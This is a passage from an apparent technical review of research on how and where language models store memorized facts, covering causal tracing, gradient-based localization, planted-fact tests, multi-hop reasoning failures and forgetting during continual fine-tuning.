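The experiment involved no intervention, so it can't show that the model uses a particular neuron to recall a particular fact. A neuron that responds to "Ilse Varga" might help produce her address or only a guess about her nationality. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of what these layers do.

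### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did intervene in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using the causal tracing described in the first section. They added noise to the name in a prompt, then restored one activation at a time from a clean run. An activation's effect is how much restoring it raises the probability of the correct answer, such as "Seattle" for the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown".

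"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring it in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, as expected, because the prediction is computed from there. When the MLP and attention outputs were restored separately at the last token of the name, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6.

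A restored activation in a low layer might matter because it already contains the answer, or because later MLP layers use it to look up the answer. To separate these possibilities, Meng and colleagues restored the stream again while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Activations in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers mostly kept it. The MLP layers in between therefore seem to do the lookup. Meng and colleagues propose that the middle MLP layers respond to the name by adding stored facts about it to the stream, and that attention in later layers copies these to the end of the prompt.

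Because of its design, tracing can miss parts of the network that contribute to the answer. The noise affects only the name, so the parts that process "email address is" stay clean and their contribution isn't measured. Restoring one activation tests whether it is enough to bring the answer back when much else is damaged. If ten layers each added a tenth of the push towards "heron48", none of them would stand out.

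Above all, tracing measures activations, and the activations at layer 15 depend on weights in all the layers before it. Meng and colleagues tried to test the weights directly by rewriting facts in a single MLP layer. Their edits carried over to reworded prompts best when made in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. They took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there, but Hase and colleagues have since disputed that tracing predicts where edits work, as a later section discusses. Meng and colleagues also conjecture that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well, so even their account narrows the location only to a range of layers.

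### Following the gradient

The gradient gives a number for every weight, so it seems a more direct guide to storage. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, used the gradient to study text that a model can recite. They tested GPT-Neo 125M, a 12-layer model trained on a public dataset called the Pile. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 paragraphs from the Pile. It reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 442 paragraphs, and made its first mistake within about ten tokens for 12,422 others.

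The gradients for memorized paragraphs were smaller overall, because the model already predicted them well, but a larger share of the gradient was in the lower layers. The researchers then computed gradients for a different goal, making one memorized paragraph less likely while leaving the model's predictions on other paragraphs unchanged. One attention head in a low layer, head 2 in layer 1, stood out.

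This head attends mainly to rare words, with a correlation of −0.97 between how common a token is and how much attention it gets. Rare words also strongly influence recitation. In a newsletter sign-up notice, replacing the word "email" with a random token spoiled 45 of the 50 tokens in the continuation, which began about 20 tokens later. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model might identify a paragraph by its rare words and use them to look up the rest. The head would then help form the query, and the text itself would be stored elsewhere.

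As a check, the researchers trained only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients for ten steps. This removed memorized paragraphs at least as well as training every weight and did less damage to the other paragraphs, while training a random 0.1% did not work. The weights with the largest gradients were therefore a good place to intervene. But activation patching, the general technique behind causal tracing, identified other components.

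Gradients can also be a misleading sign of where a fact is stored because, with the standard loss, they shrink towards zero as the probability of the right token approaches 1. If a model had learned Ilse Varga's address perfectly, the gradient for the address would be tiny at every weight, including the weights that store it. A common alternative, integrated gradients, avoids this problem by adding up gradients as a neuron's activity goes from zero to its actual value. Dai and colleagues used this method in 2022 to identify what they called knowledge neurons, small sets of neurons tied to single facts.

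### Decomposing the training run

These methods all start from a finished model. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, come closer to the locus of the update, because they measure how training itself changes the loss on a particular text. If a training step changes the weights by −u, the loss on a text x changes by

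−Φ · u = −|Φ| |u| cos(Φ, u),

where Φ is the gradient for x, averaged over the path of the step. The update u is a sum of contributions from each training text and from weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The formula is a general version of the interference term in the previous section, and since a dot product is a sum over weights, it can be split by layer. The cosine, or alignment, is positive when a contribution helps the model predict x and negative when it hurts.

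The researchers applied this to Pythia, a family of models with public training data and many saved checkpoints, and mainly to the one-billion-parameter version. They picked 64 sequences that the models could continue word for word for 32 tokens. Half were "recited", meaning they appeared more than five times in the training data, and half were "recollected", with five appearances or fewer. Another 64 sequences that the model had not memorized served as controls. At each checkpoint, the researchers added the sequences to a batch of training data and computed the update that the batch would produce. They had to estimate part of the optimizer's state and leave out its momentum, so the results are approximate.

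The alignment between a sequence's own update and its gradient was about 0.3 to 0.4 for recited text, 0.25 for recollected text and 0.18 for the controls. These figures are well below 1 largely because the optimizer rescales each weight's gradient. Alignment was highest in the lower layers. Among the types of component, it was highest in the MLP layers for both kinds of memorized text, at roughly twice the level of the controls, although for recollected text the input embeddings contributed about as much.

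The rest of the training data interfered with recited text much more than with recollected text. Its alignment with recited text turned negative early in training and kept falling, especially in layers 0 to 3, where weight decay also worked against the memorized text. Other training therefore kept degrading these memories, and each new copy of the text restored them. Recollected text met little interference, which may be why it lasted without many repetitions. But the controls met little interference too, so this can't by itself explain why a model memorizes a rare text. The higher self-alignment must also matter, and it isn't clear why some rare texts have it.

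Eichin and colleagues then set to zero the weights that had contributed most to learning the memorized sequences. They excluded the input embeddings because zeroing weights there damaged the whole model. In the billion-parameter model, zeroing one in 50,000 of the remaining weights was enough to end exact recitation, with little effect on the controls. Most of these weights were in attention layers, even though the MLP layers had shown the strongest alignment. With a single attention head disabled (head 0 in layer 0), the model could recite only 6 of the 64 sequences, but its predictions on the controls were somewhat worse. Using the same search, they found no such head in models of 1.4 billion parameters or more.

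These interventions don't show where any one sequence is stored. The researchers chose the weights by adding up influences over all 64 memorized sequences, which favours those that the sequences share. The test also counts one wrong token in 32 as a failure, so a model could lose exact recitation and still keep most of what it knew about the text.

### Why the maps differ

| Study | Material | What it measures | Where it points |
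|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | Wikipedia sentences | Which inputs activate a neuron | Surface patterns in lower MLP layers, meaning in higher ones |
| Meng and colleagues | Facts about named subjects | Which activations bring back a lost answer | Middle MLP layers, at the end of the name |
| Stoehr and colleagues | Recited paragraphs | Which weights the loss is sensitive to | Lower layers and one attention head |
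| Eichin and colleagues | Recited and recollected sequences | How training updates change the loss | Lower layers, especially MLPs |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the material being learned. A model answering a question about the Space Needle has to get from the name to one attribute, however the question is worded, whereas a model reciting a paragraph has to make dozens of predictions in a row, many of which follow easily from the words just before.

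Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, argue that even recitation mixes guessing with recall. They trained small classifiers to distinguish kinds of memorized text by the attention patterns in three Pythia models. The best division separated text the model could largely guess, because the continuation repeats the prefix or follows a template, from text it had to recall. Guessed text stood out in the lower layers, most of all at layer 6 in the largest model, and recalled text in the last layers, where each token attended mostly to the few tokens before it. They also found that 54% of the samples in Stoehr and colleagues' data were code, whose strict syntax makes it easier to guess. The prominent head in layer 1 may therefore reflect guessing more than recall.

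This can't explain the whole conflict, since Eichin and colleagues filtered out code and repetitive text and still found the lower layers most involved. But the two studies measured different things. Dentan and colleagues looked only at attention, and the layers that best distinguish recalled text from other text aren't necessarily the ones that store it. Dentan and colleagues also cite work by Huang, Yang and Potts that suggests how both findings could be right. In that work, certain words in the prefix act as triggers, and the lower layers encode a few of the coming tokens at those words. The model then fills in the rest using its general language ability, and the last layers could be doing this second step.

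The two studies also disagree about recollection. Dentan and colleagues found no separate attention pattern for rarely repeated text, and suspect that most of it has near-copies in the training data or follows a template. Such text could still differ in how much interference affects it during training, because a model could recall two texts the same way even if one had needed far more repair.

A second source of disagreement is the difference between storage and recall. In a single model, Eichin and colleagues found the strongest learning signal in the MLP layers, but the most effective weights to remove were mostly in attention. This could be because the MLP layers hold much of the text and a few attention heads supply the queries for all of it. Eichin and colleagues did not test this directly, and other explanations are possible.

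The third concerns when the model learned the material. All four studies in the table examined material learned in pretraining. Pythia could already predict more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized sequences by step 10,000, around the time its scores on a grammar test first levelled off. It was memorizing these texts while its lower layers were still developing.

When fine-tuning begins, a network already has codes for names and email addresses. In McClelland's trout simulation, where the network also had existing codes, most of the change was in the connections linking the new item to an existing code. We therefore can't assume that fine-tuning would store Ilse Varga's address in the same layers as pretraining would. A later section compares storage in early and late layers after fine-tuning.

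### Planting a fact to test the methods

Checking localization methods against one another is circular. Suppose one method scores neurons by how active they are and another by integrated gradients, and both pick out a neuron that responds to every email address. They agree because the neuron is active and affects the output, but it may hold nothing specific to Ilse Varga. Methods that share a bias will make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show they are right, and when two methods disagree, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong. A successful edit is also weak evidence of where a fact is stored, since an edit in one layer can override what another layer holds.

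Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, avoided this problem by creating cases where they knew which weights held the new information. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, which the models could not have seen in pretraining. For each sentence, they made a fresh copy of the model, chose a random 0.1% or 1% of the value columns across all its MLP layers, and trained only those columns until the model had memorized the sentence. They then tested whether five localization methods could find the neurons whose columns they had trained.

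Two of the methods come from network pruning, which removes unneeded parts of a network. They learn a mask over all the neurons at once, looking for a small set that is enough to reproduce the sentence. These are the results for GPT-2 XL with 0.1% of the columns trained:

| Method | How it scores a neuron | Planted neurons found with an equal number of picks | With five times as many picks |
|---|---|---|---|
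| Hard Concrete | Learned mask, close to on or off | 47.5% | 68.0% |
| Slimming | Learned mask, any strength | 35.4% | 69.5% |
| Zero-out | Rise in loss when the neuron is off | 14.3% | 31.9% |
| Integrated gradients | Accumulated gradient | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| Activations | Activity times size of the value | 7.5% | 30.6% |
| Random choice | None | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Every method did far better than chance. But when the methods picked as many neurons as had been planted, even the best one was wrong on more than half its picks. With five times as many picks, it found 68% of the planted neurons, and about 86% of its picks were wrong. On Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model, the best results were similar with the smaller number of picks and better with the larger number, which found 82.3% of the planted neurons. Integrated gradients, the method behind knowledge neurons, missed most of the planted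 neurons in both models.

This is good evidence that localization methods detect something real, but only limited evidence for the layer maps described above. The methods had to pick the same percentage of neurons in every layer, so the experiment mainly tested whether they could find the right neurons within a layer. When Chang and colleagues let them choose freely across layers, the methods found fewer of the planted neurons overall. The facts were also planted artificially. Ordinary training wouldn't confine a fact to a random set of columns, and some of the trained columns may have contributed nothing. The experiment didn't cover attention.

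### Neurons that several memories share

For their second test, Chang and colleagues used text that the models had memorized in pretraining, such as poems, famous quotations, software licences and contact details. Nobody knows where the models store this text, so the researchers switched off the neurons that each method had picked for one sequence and measured what the model forgot. They argue that this is a stricter check than editing, because switching neurons off gives much less freedom to produce the desired result by other means.

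In the larger Pythia model, switching off the 0.5% of neurons picked by Hard Concrete lowered accuracy on the target sequence by 57.7 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for a random 0.5%. But it also lowered accuracy on the other memorized sequences by 14.7 points. Switching off the neurons picked by integrated gradients lowered accuracy on the other sequences by 4.9 points, but on the target by only 32.3. No method thoroughly removed the target sequence without also lowering accuracy on the others.

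Another experiment compared two ways of switching off the same number of neurons in GPT-2 XL: 0.1% in each of 47 layers, or 4.7% in one layer. Spreading them out disrupted the memorized text much more in nearly every case. The exception was layer 1, but concentrating them there also badly damaged the other sequences. So the memorized text seems to be distributed over many layers, and a strong effect from a low layer may only mean that the rest of the network depends on it.

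In GPT-2 XL, the collateral damage tended to fall on related sequences. Removing one postal address also damaged other addresses, and lines from poems, Shakespeare and the Bible affected one another. Chang and colleagues give two possible explanations. The localization methods may be too imprecise to find the neurons specific to one sequence, or the model may use the same neurons for related sequences, in which case perfect localization is impossible.

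Both explanations are probably partly true. The planted sentences show that the methods are imprecise even when a sentence has its own set of trained columns. We should also expect a network that gives similar things similar codes, as the previous section described, to share neurons between addresses. Better methods could reduce the imprecision, and Boglioni and colleagues built LACUNA, covered in a later section, to measure how precisely unlearning methods target the right weights. Sharing would remain a problem even if we knew exactly which neurons held each address, because switching off the neurons for Ilse Varga's address would still damage recall of her neighbour's.

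## Does the place of storage decide whether a fact can be used in reasoning?

Fine-tuning can teach a language model to recite new facts after a few passes through the training data, but the model often can't combine them. Suppose a model learns that the embryo expresses the gene IGFBP3 and, separately, that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. To say which drug targets a gene the embryo expresses, it has to get from "embryo" to IGFBP3 and then to mecasermin. Models that correctly answer separate questions about each fact usually get such a two-hop question wrong.

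Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) call this the Knowing–Using Gap in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. (A different group identified knowledge neurons.) They say the gap arises because fine-tuning puts new facts in early or late layers, while the reasoning that needs them happens in the middle layers.

### Recall without use

The facts came from STaRK, a collection of real knowledge bases, mainly from its biomedical part. The researchers tested six Qwen and LLaMA models with roughly one to eight billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the models correctly answered at most 6% of a sample of single-fact questions. The researchers then used LoRA to train each model for 50 passes on a single set of 1,000 facts, written as questions and answers. Afterwards, Qwen-2.5-7B recalled 99.6% of the facts but correctly answered only 12.4% of the chained questions,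 such as the one about the embryo. The best model on the chained questions, LLaMA-3.1-8B, answered 18.2% correctly.

A second task was to name an entity that two facts share, such as a protein that carries two given drugs. Qwen-2.5-7B got 77.4% of these questions right. But the shared protein is also a correct answer to the question about each drug alone, so a model can name it without combining the two facts, which makes the chained questions a better test.

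In other runs, the researchers taught a model only the facts behind one question and tested it after every pass. With LoRA, models answered about a third of the chained questions correctly after 30 passes. When a model did learn to answer reliably, it did so about five or six passes after memorizing the facts. With full fine-tuning, models memorized the facts much faster. The two Qwen models tested this way then answered about 60% of the chained questions correctly, while the two LLaMA models stayed near 30%. The gap therefore varies with the training method as well as the model.

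### Copying a state between layers

Dai and colleagues looked for the missing knowledge with a technique they call self-patching. They run the two-hop question through the model and save the residual stream at the word "embryo" after, say, layer 27. Then they run the same question again, replace the stream at "embryo" after layer 18 with the saved state, and let the remaining layers run. The patch adds no outside information, so if the model now answers "mecasermin", the state at layer 27 contained something that the layers after 18 could use but that normally arrives too late for them.

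Repeating this for every pair of layers gives a square map, with the source layer on one axis and the target layer on the other. On the diagonal, the patch copies a state onto itself, so those cells show how the model performs without a patch. The researchers made these maps throughout training. Before the model had memorized the facts, patching rarely helped. Around the time it memorized them, patches between certain layers began to produce the right answer, although the model still failed without a patch. With further training, the region of successful patches grew. In some runs it reached the diagonal, which meant the model could answer without a patch, but in others it stopped growing before it got there.

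Among the runs that eventually succeeded, at least one patch already restored the answer fully at the moment of memorization in 73% of the LLaMA-3.1-8B runs and 63% of the Qwen-2.5-7B runs. The unpatched models did equally well in 12% and 5%. Dai and colleagues think the other runs stall because the loss vanishes once a model recites the single facts correctly, which leaves the gradient too small to move those facts elsewhere.

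Among the models trained on 1,000 facts, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on chained questions rose from 12.4% to 50.4% with the best patch. A state copied from an unrelated question raised it only to 19.4%. The best source layers formed an early cluster and a late cluster, and states from both worked when copied into the middle layers. Copying into the last layers never helped. Taking the state at "embryo" from the single question used in training produced much the same map (a correlation of 0.80 across layer pairs in Qwen-2.5-3B).

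### Training the layers to agree

If facts are stuck in late layers, training could bring them to the middle. Dai and colleagues added a second term to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ |h_mid − h_late|² / |h_late|²

Here h_mid and h_late are the states at the entity's name halfway and three-quarters of the way up the network, and λ sets the strength of the new term. The term's gradient treats h_late as fixed, so the term pulls h_mid towards h_late. Training still uses only single facts, and the finished model runs without patching.

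With λ = 1, accuracy on chained questions rose from 8.5% to 16.6% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen-2.5-3B. The two LLaMA models improved by about a fifth, to 10.6% and 15.7%. Recall of the single facts stayed at about 98%. The new loss beat ordinary fine-tuning in all 12 comparisons of runs with the same random seed.

### How much does misplacement explain?

The 50.4% is an upper limit because it depends on an oracle. The researchers tried every pair of layers and counted a question as rescued if any pair gave the right answer. For the 36-layer Qwen-2.5-3B, that is 1,296 attempts per question. The control used unrelated states and copied them only into the same layer, which allows 36 attempts. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting the right answer, 1,296 attempts would succeed about 73% of the time and 36 about 4%. Patches are far from independent,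 so chance can't produce that many successes, and the orderly clusters suggest that much of the effect is real. But the gap between 50.4% and 19.4% overstates the effect by an unknown amount.

Even with the oracle, half of the chained questions remained wrong. With the alignment loss, which is a fairer test because it uses one fixed pair of layers and doesn't need the answers, more than 80% remained wrong. The loss did align the layers. On the chained questions, it reduced the relative squared distance between the two states from 0.34–0.71 to about 0.001. If this mismatch were the main obstacle, removing it should have helped much more.

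It is also unclear which layer should be pulled towards the other. In pilot runs on Qwen-2.5-3B, plain fine-tuning scored 10.2%, pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 scored 15.3%, and pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 scored 15.9%. The cluster of useful early states might explain this, but the result doesn't fit the simple explanation that facts arrive too late. Location does seem to matter, since the loss gave no gain at the tokens just before the name and little gain between two late layers.

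Asking Qwen-2.5-7B to write out two reasoning steps before answering was a simpler way to fix many of these failures, and the model got 39.0% right. Writing "IGFBP3" puts the name into the prompt, so the second lookup can start again from the bottom layer. Copying a late state back to the middle may work in a similar way, by giving the model a second pass through layers it has already used. In both cases, the model already had the facts but couldn't chain them in a single pass. Dai and colleagues call the gap a routing problem, which fits this evidence better than an explanation based on storage. Like causal tracing, self-patching follows activations, so it can't show which weights hold a fact.

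### Do the training data decide?

Another view is that whether a model can reason with a fact depends on the kind of text it learned the fact from. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) compared two kinds of synthetic text about the same new facts. LLaMA and Gemma models that learned from "Referencing" text did reasonably well on every reasoning task, including two-hop questions, while models that learned from "Narrative" text did not. The paper's explanation is that models learn from narrative text which words occur together, but not the underlying association.

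Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this more closely by controlling all of their models' training data. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

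With one biography per person, the models memorized the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. A larger model trained on each biography 1,350 times did no better. With five biographies per person, each worded differently and with its sentences shuffled, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

To find out why, the researchers trained linear classifiers to read each attribute off the model's final-layer state at various points in a biography. With one fixed biography per person, the classifier for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the preceding details, which a question containing only the name doesn't supply. With five varied biographies, the classifiers could read all six attributes before the text had mentioned any of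 them, because the model had linked them directly to the name.

Varied data therefore seem to work partly by changing the place of storage, which here means a position in the text. All the classifiers read the final layer, so they can't show which layers or weights hold the employer. The two models' weights plausibly differ too, but the experiment doesn't test this. In the key-value description, one model would have a key that responds to the name, and the other would have a key that responds to a particular birth date, city and degree.

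The benefit also spreads between people. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned only on questions about these "celebrities". Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies were the same as before. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead didn't have this effect. A single page about Ilse Varga might therefore be enough for a model to learn her address in a usable form, if it had read many varied pages about other people. (Whether variety also makes knowledge last is a matter for the next section.)

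This can't fully explain the Knowing–Using Gap. In the STaRK experiments, each training question already paired a name with its answer, and the models could recall the answer from the name. They failed when they had to chain two facts.

Facts can also be inaccessible without being in the wrong layer. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) shows this theoretically for a model with only one layer. Fine-tuning makes the model's stored facts available if the examples cover enough of the templates that pretraining used to express each relation. If they cover too few, the facts can remain inaccessible. Sufficient coverage is easier to achieve if pretraining stated each fact in more ways, which agrees with the biography experiments.

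Recall is a poor guide to whether a fact will be useful. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which support new inferences, from "inert" ones, which a model can only recall. Its tests check, for example, whether a model that learns to answer "crab" for Paris also answers "crab" for Munich. A linear classifier's success at reading the existing facts before fine-tuning predicted this better than the model's recall of them did, and it remained a useful predictor after controlling for recall and for how common the subjects were.

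### Which layers each hop needs

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, controlled which weights could change as they fine-tuned OLMo-7b, a 32-layer model, on new facts. Their test questions take two steps, or hops, and combine a new fact with a fact from pretraining. In one dataset, the new fact is used in the first hop. The model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and is then asked what language people in his city speak. In the other, the new fact is used in the second hop. The model learns that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and is then asked for the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

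The paper distinguishes three groups of components. "Informative" components store the new fact in their changed weights, "upstream" ones turn the prompt into a query for it, and "downstream" ones turn the result into an answer. The paper identifies the informative components by estimating how much the answer would improve if a single component of the original model received its fine-tuned weights. When the new fact was in the first hop, the important changes were in early and middle MLP layers, at the tokens of the name. When it was in the second hop, they were in late MLP layers at the end of the prompt, with some in late attention heads.

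The researchers then froze parts of the network during fine-tuning. The numbers below are the average rank of the right answer among the available options, where 0 is perfect:

| Frozen layers | First hop: new fact | First hop: two-hop question | Second hop: new fact | Second hop: two-hop question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
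| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| All (no training) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The model learned the facts perfectly with either part frozen. But it did badly when the new fact had to serve as the first hop if the first 24 layers were frozen, and as the second hop if the last 8 were. This is better evidence that the place of storage matters than the self-patching maps, because the experiment intervenes on the weights themselves and recall stays the same. The result also makes sense because the network runs from bottom to top. The model has to find Tokyo before it can look up the language spoken there, so a fact that only becomes available in the last layers comes too late for the first hop.

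This result is limited because the model made these inferences reliably only at certain learning rates, and the split into 24 and 8 layers is coarse. With nothing frozen, fine-tuning seems to have stored the facts in both parts, which doesn't explain why the STaRK models did so badly. One difference is that their chained questions combined two new facts, while OLMo only had to combine a new fact with an old one. Picking the right answer out of a list is also easier than producing it.

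*Dynamic Weight Grafting* supports the idea of two sites. It transplants selected fine-tuned weights into the original model and finds that a new fact can enter the stream while the model processes the entity's name or at the last token before the answer. Some facts need both routes, while for others either one is enough. Feng and colleagues conclude that a knowledge edit should change a fact throughout the network if it is to generalize. Edits often fail to spread to related facts, as a later section describes.

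The training data also matter in this account, because a model needs components that use a fact, as well as the fact itself. Feng and colleagues suggest that pretraining builds these components when a model trains on an implication of a fact it has already learned. They tested this with made-up relations, in which "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". When training presented the facts before their implications, or mixed the two, the model could later draw the same kind of inference about new people. When all the implications came first, it learned the same sentences but generalized much worse.

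They also took the weight changes from the second half of training, in which the model learned the implications, and added them to a copy that had learned different facts about the same people. The average rank of the implications of those different facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13, compared with 8.38 when the added changes came from training on the implications alone. The ability to use a certain kind of fact can therefore be transferred separately from the facts, although the added changes also carried over some of the original answers.

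### The same facts in a prompt

A model can often draw inferences from text in its prompt that it can't draw after training on the same text. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two by either fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset or putting the same dataset in its prompt.

One dataset describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". After fine-tuning on sentences that began with the name, the model almost never picked the right name when given the description, a failure known as the reversal curse. With the sentences in its prompt, it was almost always right. The difference makes sense because training on "name, then description" rewards only changes that help predict the description. When the sentence is in the prompt,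 attention can use both parts of it, so the model can answer with either one.

Putting facts in the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning in other tests. With a large set of facts about invented categories, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, perhaps because related facts implied the same answer. When the training text gave only a new category's parent and the model had to infer everything else, even the prompt helped very little. The researchers tested only one model. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* found the two methods equally good at generalizing beyond the training distribution in an artificial language, so the advantage may depend on the task.

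Lampinen and colleagues also gave a model the training text in its prompt, had it write out inferences from that text, and added them to the fine-tuning data. In many cases, fine-tuning on the expanded data worked better than supplying the text in the prompt. This favours the view that the training data determine whether a fact can be used in reasoning, but the method requires someone to choose in advance which kinds of inference to write down.

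### A case for episodic memory

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, take this as an argument for a second memory system. The original argument in CLS theory for a fast hippocampal learner was that it protects the neocortex from interference. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that it also helps because recalling a whole episode lets an animal use details that didn't matter when it first encountered them. Rats that explore a maze when they aren't hungry can later go straight to the food. In some such experiments, damage to the hippocampal region impairs this ability.

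To look for the same weakness in networks, the researchers trained small transformers on codebooks, tables that translate one set of symbols into another. For some codebooks, certain entries appeared in the table but never in a training example of encoding. The models could recite these entries, and could encode with them when the table was in the prompt. Without the table, their encoding accuracy on these entries was close to zero. They did equally badly on reversals they hadn't seen in training.

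Giving the model a memory that put relevant training documents back into the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones, largely solved both problems. The memory was an oracle, like the choice of patch in self-patching, because the researchers made sure it always included a useful document. A real system would have to find the document itself. The gains were smaller in a maze task and in a more natural set of facts.

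The model also had to learn to use what it retrieved. When the researchers removed training documents that showed an inference and its basis together, accuracy with the memory fell to about 12% on reversals and 6% on codebooks. Once the model had learned to reason from a retrieved page, it could look up Ilse Varga's page and identify the bird in her address, whichever layers had stored the address during training.

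## What makes new knowledge last, and is forgotten knowledge gone?

A model may learn a new fact well enough to reason with it and still lose it when later trained on other material. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this happens. They invented twenty facts (for example, that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when it cools below −10 °C) and taught them one at a time to Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights. For each fact, they trained a new LoRA module and merged it into the model before teaching the next.

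The test questions required the model to recall a fact, reword it, apply it or combine it with other knowledge. One question was whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. To count, an answer had to conclude that the vessel would melt, not just state the fact.

One version of the experiment trained a model on the same statement of each fact, repeated in two fixed formats. The other used 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in a concrete situation, and contrasts with the common belief it contradicts. After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of the questions about the first nineteen, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

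### Later training decides

One might conclude that varied examples store a fact more firmly. O'Neill and colleagues checked this by varying the data for an early fact and for the facts after it independently. They taught a model one original fact, then ten later ones, and asked about the original. They repeated this for 24 original facts, with these results:

| Original fact | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
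|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Switching the later facts to varied examples raised accuracy on the original fact by an average of 37.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Switching the original fact itself changed accuracy by −2.4 points, indistinguishable from zero. How well the model retained a fact therefore depended on how the later facts were presented. Varied examples of a fact did help the model use it just after learning it, as in the biography experiments of the previous section, but they didn't help the model retain it.

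Smaller weight updates might explain some or all of the reason varied data causes less forgetting in later training. Twenty-four steps on one sentence move the weights further than 24 steps on different examples, and larger moves generally cause more forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for update size, so the experiment doesn't establish that variety itself reduces forgetting. Comparing the two kinds of data at equal update sizes would settle this.

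Accuracy on the earlier facts also depended on the training method. In distillation, a copy of the model with the fact in its prompt acts as a teacher, and a student without the fact in its prompt learns to match the teacher's predictions. With the same varied prompts, accuracy was 46% after ordinary fine-tuning, 27% to 31% after distillation on the student's own answers, and 13% after distillation on the teacher's answers.

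Even with that best result, the model's average score on a small benchmark of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting fell from 81.0% to 62.3% over the twenty varied writes. Some of the lost accuracy on old facts could therefore reflect general damage. That can't be the main cause, though, because the same model correctly answered 77.4% of the questions that required applying or combining facts when the relevant fact was put back in its prompt.

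### Keeping updates apart

If new learning damages old knowledge in proportion to their overlap, as the interference equation implies, then updates that don't overlap with old facts should leave them intact. O'Neill and colleagues tested this with O-LoRA, a 2023 method that keeps every earlier LoRA module in the model, frozen, and penalizes a new module for using the same input directions as the earlier ones. The penalty reduced the average overlap between modules from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (identical). Accuracy on application and composition questions about earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, which is no clear benefit over three runs.

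There was little overlap to remove. Each module reads 16 directions of a 2,560-dimensional stream, and two random sets of 16 directions would overlap by only about 0.006 (16/2,560).

The penalty also acts on the wrong overlap. For an input x, a module adds BAx to the layer's output, so a new module disturbs an old fact whenever A_new x_old is not zero. O-LoRA makes A_new orthogonal to A_old, but not to x_old. Suppose the input for an old question about Ilse Varga is (0.7, 0.7), the old module reads only the first number, and the new module reads only the second. The modules are orthogonal, but the new one still receives 0.7 from the old question and changes the answer.

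Sparse memory fine-tuning reduces the overlap between the inputs. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a 1.3-billion-weight model in which a memory of one million slots replaces the MLP in one middle layer. Each slot has a key and a value. For every token, each of four heads retrieves the 32 slots whose keys match best, and the rest contribute nothing. If training changes only the values in a few slots, a question that retrieves none of them gets the same answer as before.

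Training every slot that a new fact retrieves still caused considerable forgetting, because some of those slots do general work, such as predicting syntax. Lin and colleagues therefore rank the slots by TF-IDF, a score from document search:

score = (slot's share of retrievals in this batch) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary pretraining text (1,000 in the main experiments), and n is how many of them use the slot. A slot that all 1,000 batches use scores zero, while the logarithm is about 4.6 for a slot that only nine use. Training then changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots for each batch.

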